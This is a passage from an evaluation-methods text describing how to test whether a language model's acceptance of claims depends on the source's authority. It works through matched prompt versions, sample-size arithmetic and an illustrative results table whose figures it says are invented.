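**Source labels and matched versions.** Each claim appears in four versions, which pair each of two sources with each of two sets of evidence. As in the history swap, only the feature under test changes. The source should be "a lecturer in a psychology class" rather than "my lecturer", because a model might agree with the user's own lecturer out of sycophancy. The prompt should ask whether the claim is true, not whether the lecturer believes it, and give the options yes, no and can't tell in varying order.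 The acceptance rates in this table are invented.

| Source of the claim | Evidence in the prompt | Model accepts the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Lecturer in a psychology class | Nine of ten studies support it | 96% |
| User of an online forum | Nine of ten studies support it | 91% |
| Lecturer in a psychology class | Nine of ten studies contradict it | 30% |
| User of an online forum | Nine of ten studies contradict it | 8% |

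Running all four versions of 200 claims five times, each in a new conversation, produces 4,000 replies. Extra runs reduce only the random variation within a claim, while extra claims also reduce the effect of having chosen unusual ones. If the difference between the sources has a standard deviation of 40 points across claims, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × 40 ÷ √200 = 5.5 points. With 50 claims it would be 11 points, which is too wide to test for a 10-point difference.

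**Outcome.** The main measure compares the sources when the studies contradict the claim:

class effect = share accepted from the lecturer − share accepted from the forum user

Here the difference is 30 − 8 = 22 points, with an interval from 16.5 to 27.5, which supports the hypothesis. But the model accepts only 30% of the lecturer's claims when the studies contradict them, so it doesn't accept everything from a psychology class. Changing the evidence moves its acceptance of the lecturer's claims by 66 points, three times as much as changing the source. Some effect of the class may be reasonable, because a lecturer could know of more than ten studies.

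The result would count against the hypothesis if the whole interval for the difference in acceptance rates lay below 10 points. For example, acceptance rates of 12% and 8% would give a difference of 4 points and an interval from −1.5 to 9.5. A difference of 8 points would be inconclusive because its interval, from 2.5 to 13.5, includes 10, and the researcher would need more claims.

This conclusion needs two checks. First, the model must accept most claims when the studies support them. Otherwise, a small class effect may only mean that it answers "can't tell" to everything. Second, the researcher should try a change that shouldn't matter, such as moving the class from Tuesday to Thursday. If that shifts acceptance by several points, a class effect of the same size means little. A version with no source, as in the removal test, would show whether the lecturer raises acceptance or the forum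 lowers it.

The original item could still save work if its ratings predicted the class effect. A researcher would test this by collecting the ratings in separate conversations and comparing them with the class effect across many models. Contreras estimates that it would take about 50 models to confirm a correlation of 0.40, the highest that his own questionnaire reached with people's ratings.
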